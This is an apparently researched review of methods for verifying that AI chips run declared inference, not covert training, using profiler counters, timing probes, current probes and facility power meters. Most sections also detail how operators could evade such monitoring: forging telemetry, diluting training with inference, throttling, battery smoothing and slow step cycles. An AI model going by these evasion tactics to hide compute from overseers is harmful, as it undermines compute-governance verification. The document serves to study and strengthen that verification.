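The main obstacle is how much profiling slows the work. Rahman and Tajdari put *Wave*'s overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so the work takes 13 to 54 times as long. Nsight Compute often has to run the same kernel several times because the chip can't record every counter at once. A verifier willing to slow a service by 10% could profile between 0.2% and 0.8% of its work. Random samples of that size could still reveal a job that ran all the time, but the operator would notice the slowdown immediately and could suspend a hidden job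 until the profiling ended.

### When the operator controls the readings

All of these readings pass through software before anyone sees them. The chip's firmware reads the sensors and passes the values to a driver, and a monitoring program collects them and sends them on. A cloud company monitoring a customer runs most of this software itself, so the customer has little chance to interfere. When a treaty verifier monitors an operator, however, the operator runs all of it and could send readings recorded during genuine inference.

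The classifier's results hold only if the readings are real, and Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that this would require:

1. A protected reading path, so that the monitoring program gets its values from a source the operator can't alter.
2. A signed channel. The chip would sign each reading with a key built into the hardware and include a fresh number from the verifier, so that the operator couldn't substitute or replay old readings.
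3. Verified monitoring software, so that the operator couldn't install a version that labels everything as inference.

No chip on the market combines all three. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed record of its activity, and that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. So the reading path is still missing. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data while the chip processes it, offers some basic sealing of telemetry but, according to Monfared and colleagues, doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how the chip's resources were used.

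Verified software is the most advanced of the three. It relies on attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of exactly which program is running. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this service, argues that attestation lets an auditor and an AI developer agree on a computation without trusting each other. Its account shows that the technology works commercially, but the company is not a neutral judge of the technology's security.

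Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that is supposed to be sealed off from the rest of the machine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers these environments promising for monitoring but finds it unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical. They list repeated successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions and note that NVIDIA's is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. An operator that keeps the chips in its own building could attempt such an attack.

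An outside power meter could expose some false readings. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's measurements with NVML's. For ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every watt that NVML reported, although individual readings were typically 38 watts off the trend. The plug also detected extra power use that NVML missed when some disguises kept the computer's main processor busy. The rest of the machine then drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

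### Probes that don't rely on the counters

Monfared and colleagues avoid the trust problem by ignoring the counters. The verifier sends the chip a task and times the answer. If other work is competing for the same part of the chip, the answer arrives late. They built four such probes:

- A search puzzle, in which the chip tries random inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. It loads the memory and the general-purpose cores.
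- A chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra cores can't shorten it.
- A puzzle made of large matrix products, which loads the tensor cores.
- A memory test, in which the chip has to keep a large block of random data in HBM and use it to answer questions that arrive at random times.

Checking the answers takes little computation. In the third probe, the chip multiplies two tables, each with 32,768 rows and columns, which takes about 70 trillion FLOP. The verifier can test the result by multiplying the tables by a few random lists of numbers. With the five rounds that Monfared and colleagues used, this test takes roughly a two-thousandth of the arithmetic that the chip does.

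All three timing puzzles slowed down when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Luck affects how long each solution to the search puzzle takes, so a reliable average requires many solutions. With n solutions, the random error in the average time is 1/√n of the average. Monfared and colleagues recommend a minimum of about 20 solutions, which gives an error of 22%. A hidden job that took 30% of the chip's speed would lengthen the average by 43%, only about twice that error. Times for the chained calculation vary much less.

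The memory test produced the clearest result. With a 60 GB block on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's main memory than when it was in HBM. When Monfared and colleagues loaded a 72-billion-parameter model that needed the space, part of the block moved out of HBM and the delay was obvious.

Each approach burdens honest operators. The timing puzzles run continuously, so they use extra power and noticeably slow a chatbot service. The memory test barely affects speed but occupies most of the chip's memory. On an 80 GB H100, a 60 GB block leaves 20 GB, so the 70B model in the example would need at least eight chips instead of two just to hold its weights.

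The probes also can't identify training, because a slow answer shows only that something is using the chip. Monfared and colleagues ran the probes only alongside inference. They don't report how often the probes would miss hidden work or raise a false alarm, since they leave the choice of thresholds to later research. They propose using small rounding differences between GPU models to confirm that the right type of chip has answered, but this wouldn't stop an operator from passing the task to an undeclared chip of the same model.

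These limits matter less for chips that should be idle. If an operator declares that a group of H100s is idle, a late answer would contradict that, whether the hidden work was training or inference.

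## What meters outside the chip can record

A power meter that the verifier owns and seals avoids falsified readings, but it measures only electricity, so the verifier has to rely on how much energy the chips use and when.

How much timing detail a meter can record depends on where it is placed. A probe on one chip's power cable can record changes in power that last less than a thousandth of a second. A meter at the entrance to a data centre records the combined power draw of thousands of chips, perhaps ten times a second.

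### A probe on one chip's power cable

Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of an H200. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, and they sampled its signal ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, plus 25 other activities such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle. They recorded each model ten times in each of four modes: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation.

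The inference was all prefill-style forward passes, with the same batch size as the training. This makes the 97% accuracy more impressive, because prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. The classifier also reached this accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. But the recordings contain no decode, and every text was 512 tokens long, so they don't show how accurate the classifier would be on the changing mix of work in a real service.

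The classifier used 30 statistics that describe only the shape of the signal, not the level of power. The coil doesn't register a steady current in any case. At a lower sampling rate of 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still 94.6%, because nearly all the variation in the current is slower than 20,000 cycles a second.

The optimizer update stood out most, appearing in the recording as a brief dip. The current fluctuates strongly while the arithmetic units are busy with the forward and backward passes, but the fluctuations weaken during the update because the units spend most of their time waiting for memory.

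Gargiulo then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises. The detection rates below are 95% intervals across the 17 models, and the losses of speed cover the four models with published figures:

| Disguise | Caught by a classifier trained on ordinary recordings | Caught after training on the other disguises too | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
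| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with a rule for the dip | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

A 28% loss of speed makes a run take 1.4 times as long, and a 69% loss makes it take 3.3 times as long, whether or not the disguise works.

Diluted LoRA was the hardest to catch because the update filled only about 1% of the recording, or 50 milliseconds. That is too little to change statistics calculated over five seconds. Gargiulo therefore added a rule that looks for the dip directly:

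dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median)

Both quantities measure the strength of the fluctuations. If the median is 100 and the lowest average is 32, the depth is 0.68, which was typical for diluted LoRA. The rule flagged dips deeper than a threshold, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 across versions of the classifier. It also required most of the remaining variation to be slow, because fluctuations also weaken when a chip is idle, but what remains then is mainly high-frequency noise.

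The threshold was the lowest that caused no extra false alarms on the ordinary recordings. When Gargiulo chose the threshold using some of those recordings and tested it on others, the rule did cause extra false alarms. The figure of at least 98% is therefore a fair measure of how visible the dip was, but a verifier would have to accept more false alarms than the original test suggests.

The rule also relies on long updates, but each of 512 H200s training the 70B example would finish its update in 0.86 milliseconds. Even if the chip's signal dropped to zero for that long, the 20-millisecond average would fall by only about 4%, far short of the threshold. The probe is fast enough for a much shorter averaging window, but Gargiulo had no cluster to test one on.

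### Comparing the current with declared work

A verifier can instead compare a chip's current with a baseline recorded during approved work, as Scher and Thiergart proposed. Tom Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, tested the idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using the same type of probe and chip as Gargiulo.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained or served a small language model with 168 million parameters, did other work or sat idle. Kimpson trained the detector, an isolation forest, only on recordings of declared decode, prefill and idle time. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the recordings at random values. A five-second window that differs from the rest ends up alone after a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of windows in separate recordings of decode and idle time exceeded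 it. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

On the test day, the chip switched between inference and hidden training. The detector detected all 188 complete training episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on are weaker evidence. In development recordings, the detector also flagged every window in which training ran as a second process beside inference. It learned from no examples of training, so these results can't come from memorising particular disguises.

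The false-alarm rate is less certain. There were no false alarms during declared decode, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so the true rate could be as high as six an hour. There was one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time. The test day included no prefill. Kimpson also left out diluted LoRA, the disguise that had worked best against earlier classifiers.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. It also flagged every window of a run that computed updates but discarded them, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

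### When the reference recordings are wrong

The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. Without recordings of the idle chip, which inspectors might forget to make, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

Other mistakes are much harder to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings the detector learned from, but kept it in the recordings used to set the threshold, the unfamiliar idle windows raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms.

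An operator could cause a similar failure by training during the reference recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the detection threshold hid the run that most resembled declared work. Adding about four minutes of training to 57 minutes of the recordings that the detector learned from hid full fine-tuning completely, but the detector still caught LoRA every time.

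The verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking for an alarm. This would expose the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but not the one with 90 seconds of contamination, which flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the better-hidden run. The test therefore has to use training that is as hard to distinguish from the declared work as anything the operator might hide.

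The verifier would also need recordings from several days. In one check, a short reference made on a single day flagged 29% of decode windows from other days.

A classifier trained elsewhere would avoid the need for reference recordings, but it may fail on services that weren't in its training data. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo's classifier from the published recordings and tested them on the new data. The version trained on disguises caught all the training that ran beside inference, but it labelled all the declared prefill as training too. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4% of prefill, but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely.

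This is likely because the diluted recordings contain a lot of inference labelled as training, so the first version may have learned to flag prefill. The rebuilding may also have caused some of the error, since the rebuilt classifier was 91% accurate on Gargiulo's own recordings instead of 97%. Either way, the first version would raise constant false alarms in a data centre that runs a lot of prefill.

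### The rhythm of a training cluster

The chips in a large training run draw more power while computing than while exchanging gradients, so the whole facility's power draw rises and falls once per training step.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, tests whether a facility meter could detect this rhythm. The researchers had no measurements from a large data centre, so they simulated one. They assumed, from published figures, that training repeats a cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, with computation taking up 55–80% of each cycle and power draw falling by about 30% during synchronisation. Inference servers add and remove requests at every decode step, so the simulated inference has no steady rhythm.

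On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, this cycle changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. The cycle becomes strong when many chips synchronise, so a distant meter can record it even though a probe on an isolated chip barely detects it.

Even an honest run doesn't keep perfect time. One slow chip holds up all the others, and heat or a congested network can change the length of a step for hours. A standard test for a fixed frequency found 98% of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 59% when it typically drifted by 0.1 cycles a second. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar, Viterbi tracking, that follows a rhythm as it moves:

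1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, calculate how far every frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second stands above the median.
3. Find the path through the frames that collects the highest total, subtracting a penalty whenever the frequency jumps.
4. Divide by the number of frames and compare the result with a threshold.

Each strength is the natural logarithm of its ratio to the median, so a rhythm 7.4 times as strong as the median scores 2. If it keeps that strength for ten frames and moves by one frequency step, its final score is (10 × 2 − 1) / 10 = 1.9. One inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, because its random peaks did not line up from frame to frame.

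The tracker found at least 96% of undisguised runs, even with large drifts, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had almost the same effect, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out.

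Some real training runs also have slower steps than any the researchers simulated. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a training step for Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds, or 0.16 cycles a second, well below the range that the tracker searched. A verifier could use longer frames to search for slower rhythms, but the study doesn't show how well that would work.

### The price of breaking the rhythm

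The researchers tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of them. Adding random idle time hid at most 24% of windows, and made the run take 159% longer. Only large variations in the amount of work per step hid more than half:

| Variation in work per step | Windows hidden | Extra compute to reach the same loss | Runs caught within a day |
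|---|---|---|---|
| With a larger average step | 55% | 267% | 100% |
| With the same average step | 73% | 93% | 87% |

Both versions keep the chips busy, so all of the overhead comes from the inefficiency of large batches. Retuning the optimizer reduced the 93% to 81%.

The researchers measured these overheads on a model with 30 million parameters, and they may be much lower in a frontier run. The small model's normal batch was already more than half its critical batch size, so enlarging it wasted a lot of data. In the 70B example, a batch of a million tokens is less than 1% of the estimated critical batch size of 118 million. The critical batch size is smaller early in training, but after that the operator could vary its batches considerably and waste much less data. The 93–267% is therefore weak evidence about the overhead a state would face.

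Watching for a day helps because weak evidence accumulates. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three flags at an honest facility. A disguised run that the tracker caught in only 8% of windows would produce about 23. The study uses a more careful version of this reasoning, which falsely flagged about 0.1% of honest facilities over a day. Within six hours, it had caught every run with the larger average step. Of the 200 runs in the second row of the table, 13% went undetected all day. For nearly all of those, the evidence did not grow over time, so watching longer would not have helped.

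Permitted equipment can create its own rhythms. The power controller on an A100 produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers aren't synchronised. For 10,000 chips, their combined rhythm would be about 100 times as strong as one chip's, while a synchronised training rhythm would be 10,000 times as strong. A group of servers that runs only prefill under constant load is more worrying, since it may repeat a steady cycle of computing and communicating. The simulated inference didn't include such a group, so the 1% false-alarm rate doesn't cover one.

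An operator could also install batteries that discharge during the high-power phase and recharge during the low one. This would flatten the load at the meter without slowing the training, but the operator would have to buy the batteries and replace them as they wore out. Grid operators already want large training sites to smooth their demand, so batteries alone would not be suspicious. The verifier could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or measure the batteries' own current, which would change with each phase of the training. If the batteries were inside the racks, the meter would have to be there too.

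### Why energy is a poor count of operations

A rule that caps compute requires the verifier to know how much arithmetic the chips did, whatever its rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden arithmetic would be consistent with a given energy reading. They started from a simple relationship:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + background power

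The meter gives only the left-hand side, and the operator can influence everything on the right. A chip spends energy each time one of its circuits switches between 0 and 1, so the energy per operation depends on how many circuits switch and at what voltage. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found these ranges:

- The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, from FP32 down to 8-bit integers.
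- The numbers being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.88. Zeros cost the least, because few circuits switch.
- The voltage could change it by a factor of about 1.5, though this is an estimate from other work, because they could not control the chip's clock speed.
- The location of the data changed it by only 4%, because the matrix products they tested did so much arithmetic per byte.

Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules across the combinations measured, so one kilowatt-hour could power between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

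### A limit on hidden compute

The range narrows if the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran, and that it used FP16. Such work costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Kimpson and colleagues then express the hidden work as a share of the FP16 operations that the chip could do at full speed. It has to satisfy two limits:

hidden share ≤ declared share × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

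hidden share ≤ 2 × (1 − declared share)

The first limit comes from the energy used per operation, which depends on the data. The verifier must allow 2.19 picojoules for every declared operation, in case the data requires that much. An operator that used data needing only 1.10 picojoules per operation could use the rest for hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The 0.26 figure comes from background power, which could vary by about 41 watts depending on what the chip had been doing.

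The second limit is time. Hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, but an A100 can do twice as many operations in that time with 8-bit arithmetic as with FP16. The worst case for the verifier is when the declared work takes 42% of capacity. Energy then allows a hidden share of about 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16, and time allows the same. In theory, the operator could hide more operations than the chip could do in FP16 at full capacity.

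Real programs may be unable to reach 1.16, because the calculation assumes the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest background power and the lowest energy use for hidden work all at once. To test what is possible in practice, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs with almost the same total energy. In each pair, one run did only the declared work, on data that takes more energy to process, while the other did the declared work on data that takes less energy and added hidden 8-bit operations. The largest hidden share that passed the energy test was 0.41. The true worst case for an A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too large for a useful cap on compute.

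The verifier can lower the upper limit by learning more or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in FP16 | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested 8-bit transformer blocks | 0.071 |
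| The background power of a chip that is already in use | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work lowers the limit only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed, because voltage changes with it. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, though Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it. The limit of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's and operator's chips differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, but chips from different manufacturers might differ by 0.2 picojoules, which would raise the limit to 0.54.

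The largest improvement after that comes from assuming that the operator wants to hide useful work. The 0.51 picojoule figure is for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Transformer blocks built from a real model and running on real text use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy is enough for at most about a fifth as many operations. That minimum is reasonable for the blocks tested, but other useful work might use less energy.

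Newer chips could loosen the limits. Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit integers unsuitable for pretraining and calculate a limit of 0.66 if the hidden work has to use FP16, but developers now train large models in FP8 and FP4. On a GB300, FP4 arithmetic is six times as fast as BF16, so the same free time would fit three times as much hidden work as in the A100 calculation. Someone would have to measure energy use again to find the new energy limit.

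The readings also came from the A100's own energy counter. An outside meter would include losses in power supplies and perhaps cooling, which would add to the uncertainty about background power. No version of the calculation yet covers a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among chips. Even if the most favourable figure of 0.059 held for every chip, an operator with about 11,000 A100s could still hide 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, as many as it takes to train the 70B example on 15 trillion tokens.

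### Pattern and amount

The classifiers can succeed even though the limits on hidden compute are weak, because the classifiers and the energy calculation behind those limits use different parts of the signal. Gargiulo's and Kimpson's detectors ignore the level of power, and the facility tracker compares each frequency only with others in the same frame. The energy calculation adds up all the power and ignores its timing. An operator can nearly double the energy of a multiplication by changing the numbers being multiplied, but this does not remove the update or stop the chips from waiting for one another.

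A power meter is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on large training runs than a cap on their size. If a facility has declared only inference, a steady training rhythm is a reason to investigate, even when the verifier can't tell how much arithmetic produced it. If the facility may fine-tune models, the verifier should expect that rhythm and would have to estimate the size of the run from the energy reading. An operator could then exceed its declared compute by at least 41% of an A100's capacity without using more energy than the declared work might.

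## The combined cost of suppressing the signatures

A disguise that reduces one signature often doesn't affect the others, so an operator monitored by several instruments may need several disguises at once. Their overhead takes different forms, such as lost speed, extra arithmetic and extra data. A common measure is the compute or chip time of the disguised run divided by what an undisguised run would need for the same model. A disguise that halves training speed has a ratio of 2, and one that requires 93% more data has a ratio of 1.93.

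In the next table, measured prices come from real training runs, and estimated prices come from calculations for the 70B example.

| Signature | Who can observe it | What the operator gives up | Price | Basis | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arithmetic per token | A verifier with a power meter and a reliable token count | About three tokens of prefill per hidden training token | 1, plus the displaced work | Estimated | Energy that the declared work can't explain |
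| Stored activations | A verifier with trustworthy memory counters | Time, to recompute them | 1.27–1.39 | Measured | A backward pass through the layers |
| Optimizer state | A verifier who tests memory across the cluster | Almost nothing, if it has many chips | About 1 | Estimated | The same total, spread thinly |
| Frequent weight updates | A verifier who can check the weights | Extra data, because batches are larger | 1.25 on 512 chips or 3 on 4,096, at one update a minute | Estimated | Changed weights |
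| High arithmetic per byte | A verifier with trustworthy activity counters | Arithmetic speed | At least 2.5, to imitate decode for 64 users | Estimated | Too few answers for the declared service |
| High-precision arithmetic | A verifier with counters for each number format | A loss up to about 1.5% higher | 1 or less | Measured | High-precision gradient sums |
| Gradient exchange | The owner of the switches or cable taps | Some chip time, and perhaps model quality | About 1.06 | Measured | Equal bursts in both directions |
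| Dip in one chip's current | The owner of a current probe | Training speed | 1.4–3.3 | Measured | A shorter or rarer dip |
| Rhythm of the whole cluster | The owner of a facility meter | Extra data, because batches are uneven | 1.9–3.7 | Price measured on a small model, detection simulated | A weak rhythm that adds up over a day |

Most of the signatures that cost little to suppress are ones that honest developers already reduce to save money. These developers split optimizer state across chips, train in low-precision formats and exchange gradients less often, so an operator that does the same loses little and attracts no suspicion.

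The rows that rely on on-chip counters apply only if the operator can't falsify the readings. An operator that could falsify them would have little need to disguise the training itself.

A verifier can increase the overhead of some methods of hiding training by restricting the hardware as well as monitoring it. For example, the limit of 125 KB/s between groups of chips would increase the overhead of low-communication training from a factor of about 1.06 to about 60.

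### Savings that conflict

Recomputation saves memory, but its extra forward pass makes training easier to find for any verifier who can check the token count.

Splitting the model among more chips saves memory on each one but can add traffic. If the chips split the weights as well as the optimizer state, they have to collect the weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then combine the gradients. In the 70B example, that raises the traffic per step from 282 GB to 423 GB. The chips also have to collect the weights for every micro-batch, so updating less often no longer reduces the traffic much. To keep traffic between groups low, an operator has to hold a full copy of the training state in each group.

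Updating the weights less often also conflicts with minimizing memory use, because the chips must then keep the 282 GB running sum of gradients instead of freeing each layer's gradient immediately.

Larger batches also need more data, especially if their sizes vary. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a model of the same form as Bergsma and colleagues', in which the data needed grows in proportion to the batch size plus the critical batch size. In the experiment with the disguise that needed the most extra data, the critical batch size was about 14 micro-batches, and the average batch grew from 8 to 25. Steady batches of 25 would need (25 + 14) / (8 + 14), or 1.8, times as much data as batches of 8. Because the batches varied widely, the model predicted 2.6 times as much, and the measured figure was 3.7. Most of the increase therefore came from the variation, and the model underestimated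 it.

The same formula gives a much smaller increase in data for a large run. With a critical batch size of 118 million tokens, tripling a steady batch of one million tokens would add only 1.7% to the data needed.

### Sacrifices that overlap and costs that multiply

Larger batches make weight writes and gradient exchanges less frequent, so an operator can suppress both signatures with a single increase in training time. Suppose 512 H200s train the 70B example in four groups of 128, each with its own copy of the model. With a batch of a million tokens, the chips update the weights every 2 seconds, and each group sends about 102 GB/s of gradients. If the operator raises the batch to 118 million tokens, updates come about four minutes apart and the average traffic falls to 0.87 GB/s. The run then needs twice as much data, so it takes 720 days instead of 360.

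The change may also defeat the facility meter as tested, because the tracker looked only for cycles lasting between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. The operator can make each step longer than 3.3 seconds with a batch of only about 1.6 million tokens, which adds roughly 0.5% to the data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* excludes such slow cycles from its threat model, but a real verifier would have to search for them because they require so little extra data.

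Now suppose the operator also recomputes all its activations. Each token takes a third more arithmetic, and the run already needs twice as many tokens, so the two prices multiply:

2 × 1.33 ≈ 2.7

The 360-day run now takes 960 days.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the cost of evasion adds up when a verifier monitors chips, clusters and whole facilities. This is true when the operator must make a different sacrifice to evade each instrument, but larger batches could weaken the evidence at all three levels.

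Using LoRA can offset part of the slowdown from mixing training with inference. LoRA usually trains faster than full fine-tuning, so the 34–69% loss of speed that Gargiulo measured for diluted LoRA came from the inference. For the 70B example, LoRA needs about two thirds of the arithmetic per token that full fine-tuning does. An operator could spend half its chip time on inference and still need only about 1.3 times (0.67 × 2) the chip time of full fine-tuning alone, provided that an adapter can learn what the operator wants to teach.

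Nobody has measured a large training run that tries to suppress every signature at once. The facility study tested its methods of hiding signatures one at a time. Multiplying all the overheads in the table would count some of the losses twice.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Dilution spaces training out among permitted work. Every signature still appears at full strength while the chips are training, but they train for only a small share of the time. The length of the run is:

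seconds = total FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × share of time spent training)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 16 times as large as the 70B run. On 100,000 H200-class chips at 40% utilization (the share of peak speed that the chips reach while they train), it would take 29 days without dilution. If training filled only 5% of the time, it would take 585 days.

| Share of time spent training | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 1 million chips |
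|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 50% | 59 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| 20% | 146 days | 29 days | 15 days |
| 5% | 585 days | 117 days | 59 days |
| 1% | 8 years | 585 days | 293 days |

At a 5% share, the operator needs 160,000 chips to finish within a year, or 2 million to finish in the original 29 days. These figures assume that extra chips speed up the run in proportion, which becomes harder to achieve as batches grow. Slowdowns from other concealment measures multiply the slowdown from dilution, so full recomputation would lengthen the 585-day run to 780 days.

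The hidden run uses the same 2.9 million chip-days of training however thinly the operator spreads it. If the chips sit idle or answer made-up questions for the other 95% of the time, the operator uses up 58.5 million chip-days and wastes most of them. If they serve real customers during that time, the operator loses only 5% of its service, so dilution makes the run take 20 times as long but requires almost no extra compute.

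An operator with enough chips can also dilute training in space, by running inference on other chips at the same time. It could train on 100,000 of a facility's 500,000 chips, run inference on the rest, and finish training in 29 days. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated this kind of mixture with training at 20–90% of the AI load, and the tracker found every run. A verifier who probed 14 chips at random would also have about a 96% chance of including at least one training chip.

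### What dilution hides

Dilution weakens averages much more than it weakens surprise checks. Suppose an inspector can recognise training from a few seconds of measurement and arrives about every ten days, without giving the operator time to stop. During the undiluted 29-day run, the inspector would see training on two or three visits. During the 585-day run, each of 58 visits has a 5% chance of finding it:

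1 − 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 95%

The expected number of hits is still about three, because the operator trains for 29 days in total either way. More chips help the operator by reducing that total. With a million chips, the run ends after 59 days, and six visits have only a 26% chance of finding it. The inspector would have to visit daily to restore the 95% chance.

A permanent meter gives the verifier many more chances to detect training, but false alarms then become the main problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of readings from permitted work. At that rate, it would flag about 88 of the 2,880 half-minute windows in a day on a chip running only inference. If training completely filled 5% of the windows, the count would rise to about 226. A verifier could easily see that difference if it knew how often that service was normally flagged.

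An operator can also spread training out so that no window contains much of it. Rahman and Tajdari tried mixing each portion of training with 2 to 20 times as much inference. If those multiples count batches of equal size, and inference does only the forward pass, training filled between 60% and 13% of the time, so it would take 1.7 to 7.7 times as long on the same hardware. The classifier, trained on other disguises, detected these mixtures 87% of the time on average.

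Using more chip time does not reliably hide training better. In another set of tests, Rahman and Tajdari left the chip idle for up to 95% of the time, which implies using up to 20 times as much chip time, and the classifier still had an average detection rate of 97.6%. But with inside knowledge of an earlier classifier, they designed a schedule that trained for 40% of the time, which takes only 2.5 times as much chip time. Tactics of this kind evaded that classifier up to 94% of the time, until the researchers retrained it. An operator that learns how the monitor works can save far more chip time than one that simply trains more slowly.

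### Whether the cost is unviable

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that, if the hardware protects the counter readings, an evader can use only dilution and idle time, whose economics are "unviable at frontier scale". They give no calculation for this, and leave to future work the question of how much the strongest evasions reduce performance.

The claim is convincing for a company that would have to rent extra chips. If an undisguised run costs $50 million, renting 20 times as many chip-hours costs $1 billion, and the company gets nothing for the extra $950 million unless it can sell the inference. A company that already runs a large chatbot service could instead take 5% of the chip time from its customers, and the disadvantage would mostly be delay. For a company racing its rivals, however, a delay of a year and a half could make the new model obsolete before it is finished.

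A state may care less about either cost. Scher and Thiergart give the example of training that normally uses 40% of a chip's peak speed and inference that uses 20%. The figures are illustrative because companies rarely publish real ones. Slowing training to match inference would double its length or the number of chips it needs, and they think a state might accept that. On the 100,000 chips in the example, the run would take 59 days instead of 29. They are less sure that an operator could imitate inference precisely enough to fool a classifier.

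When discussing how states might remove safeguards from a trained model, Scher and Thiergart consider attackers willing to spend more than the original training cost, as long as nobody finds out. No single multiplier in the table would deter a government with that attitude. Even the highest, 3.7, would lengthen the 29-day run to only 107 days.

The agreement itself also makes delay less of a disadvantage for a cheater. In an open race, other developers would keep improving their models during the 585 days. If the agreement stops everyone else from training larger models, the cheater may still be ahead when its run ends.

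A longer run still carries risks. Scher and Thiergart expect better algorithms and chips to reduce the resources needed for a given level of ability. If the compute requirement halved every year, then by the end of the diluted run's 585 days, a rival could match its result with about a third of the compute. A longer run also gives staff more time to report it, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. They think whistleblowers are more likely in companies than in states.

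Rahman and Tajdari's conclusion is therefore too broad. For a state with a million chips in real use, a 5% share means a delay of about two months, so using that share is a serious option if the monitor can't detect it.

### Whether training or inference is the right question

Even a verifier who could always distinguish training from inference might learn too little to check compliance with an agreement. An agreement could allow training on some data but not on other data, or allow a model to answer medical questions but not to plan cyberattacks. A developer could also do much of its work through inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that generating synthetic training data might one day take more compute than training itself. A monitor that detects only weight updates would miss most of that effort.

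The alternative is to log every workload and check a random sample by re-running it in a data centre that both sides trust and that reports only whether the results match. According to Scher and Thiergart, this could confirm nearly any property of a training run, including its data and the model's design. It should also hold up better than power signatures when developers change how they train models.

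The verifier can keep costs down by checking a random sample of jobs. If 300 sampled jobs all match their records, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false, whether the operator logged ten thousand jobs or ten billion.

The main difficulty is building a data centre that rival states would both trust with their code and models. Each side would have to believe that no supplier had hidden a weakness in the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that rerunning would take one to five years to develop, compared with less than two years for power and network measurements backed by temporary access to code. The shorter estimate now looks optimistic, because the experiments from 2026 cover only single chips, servers with at most eight GPUs, and simulated facilities.

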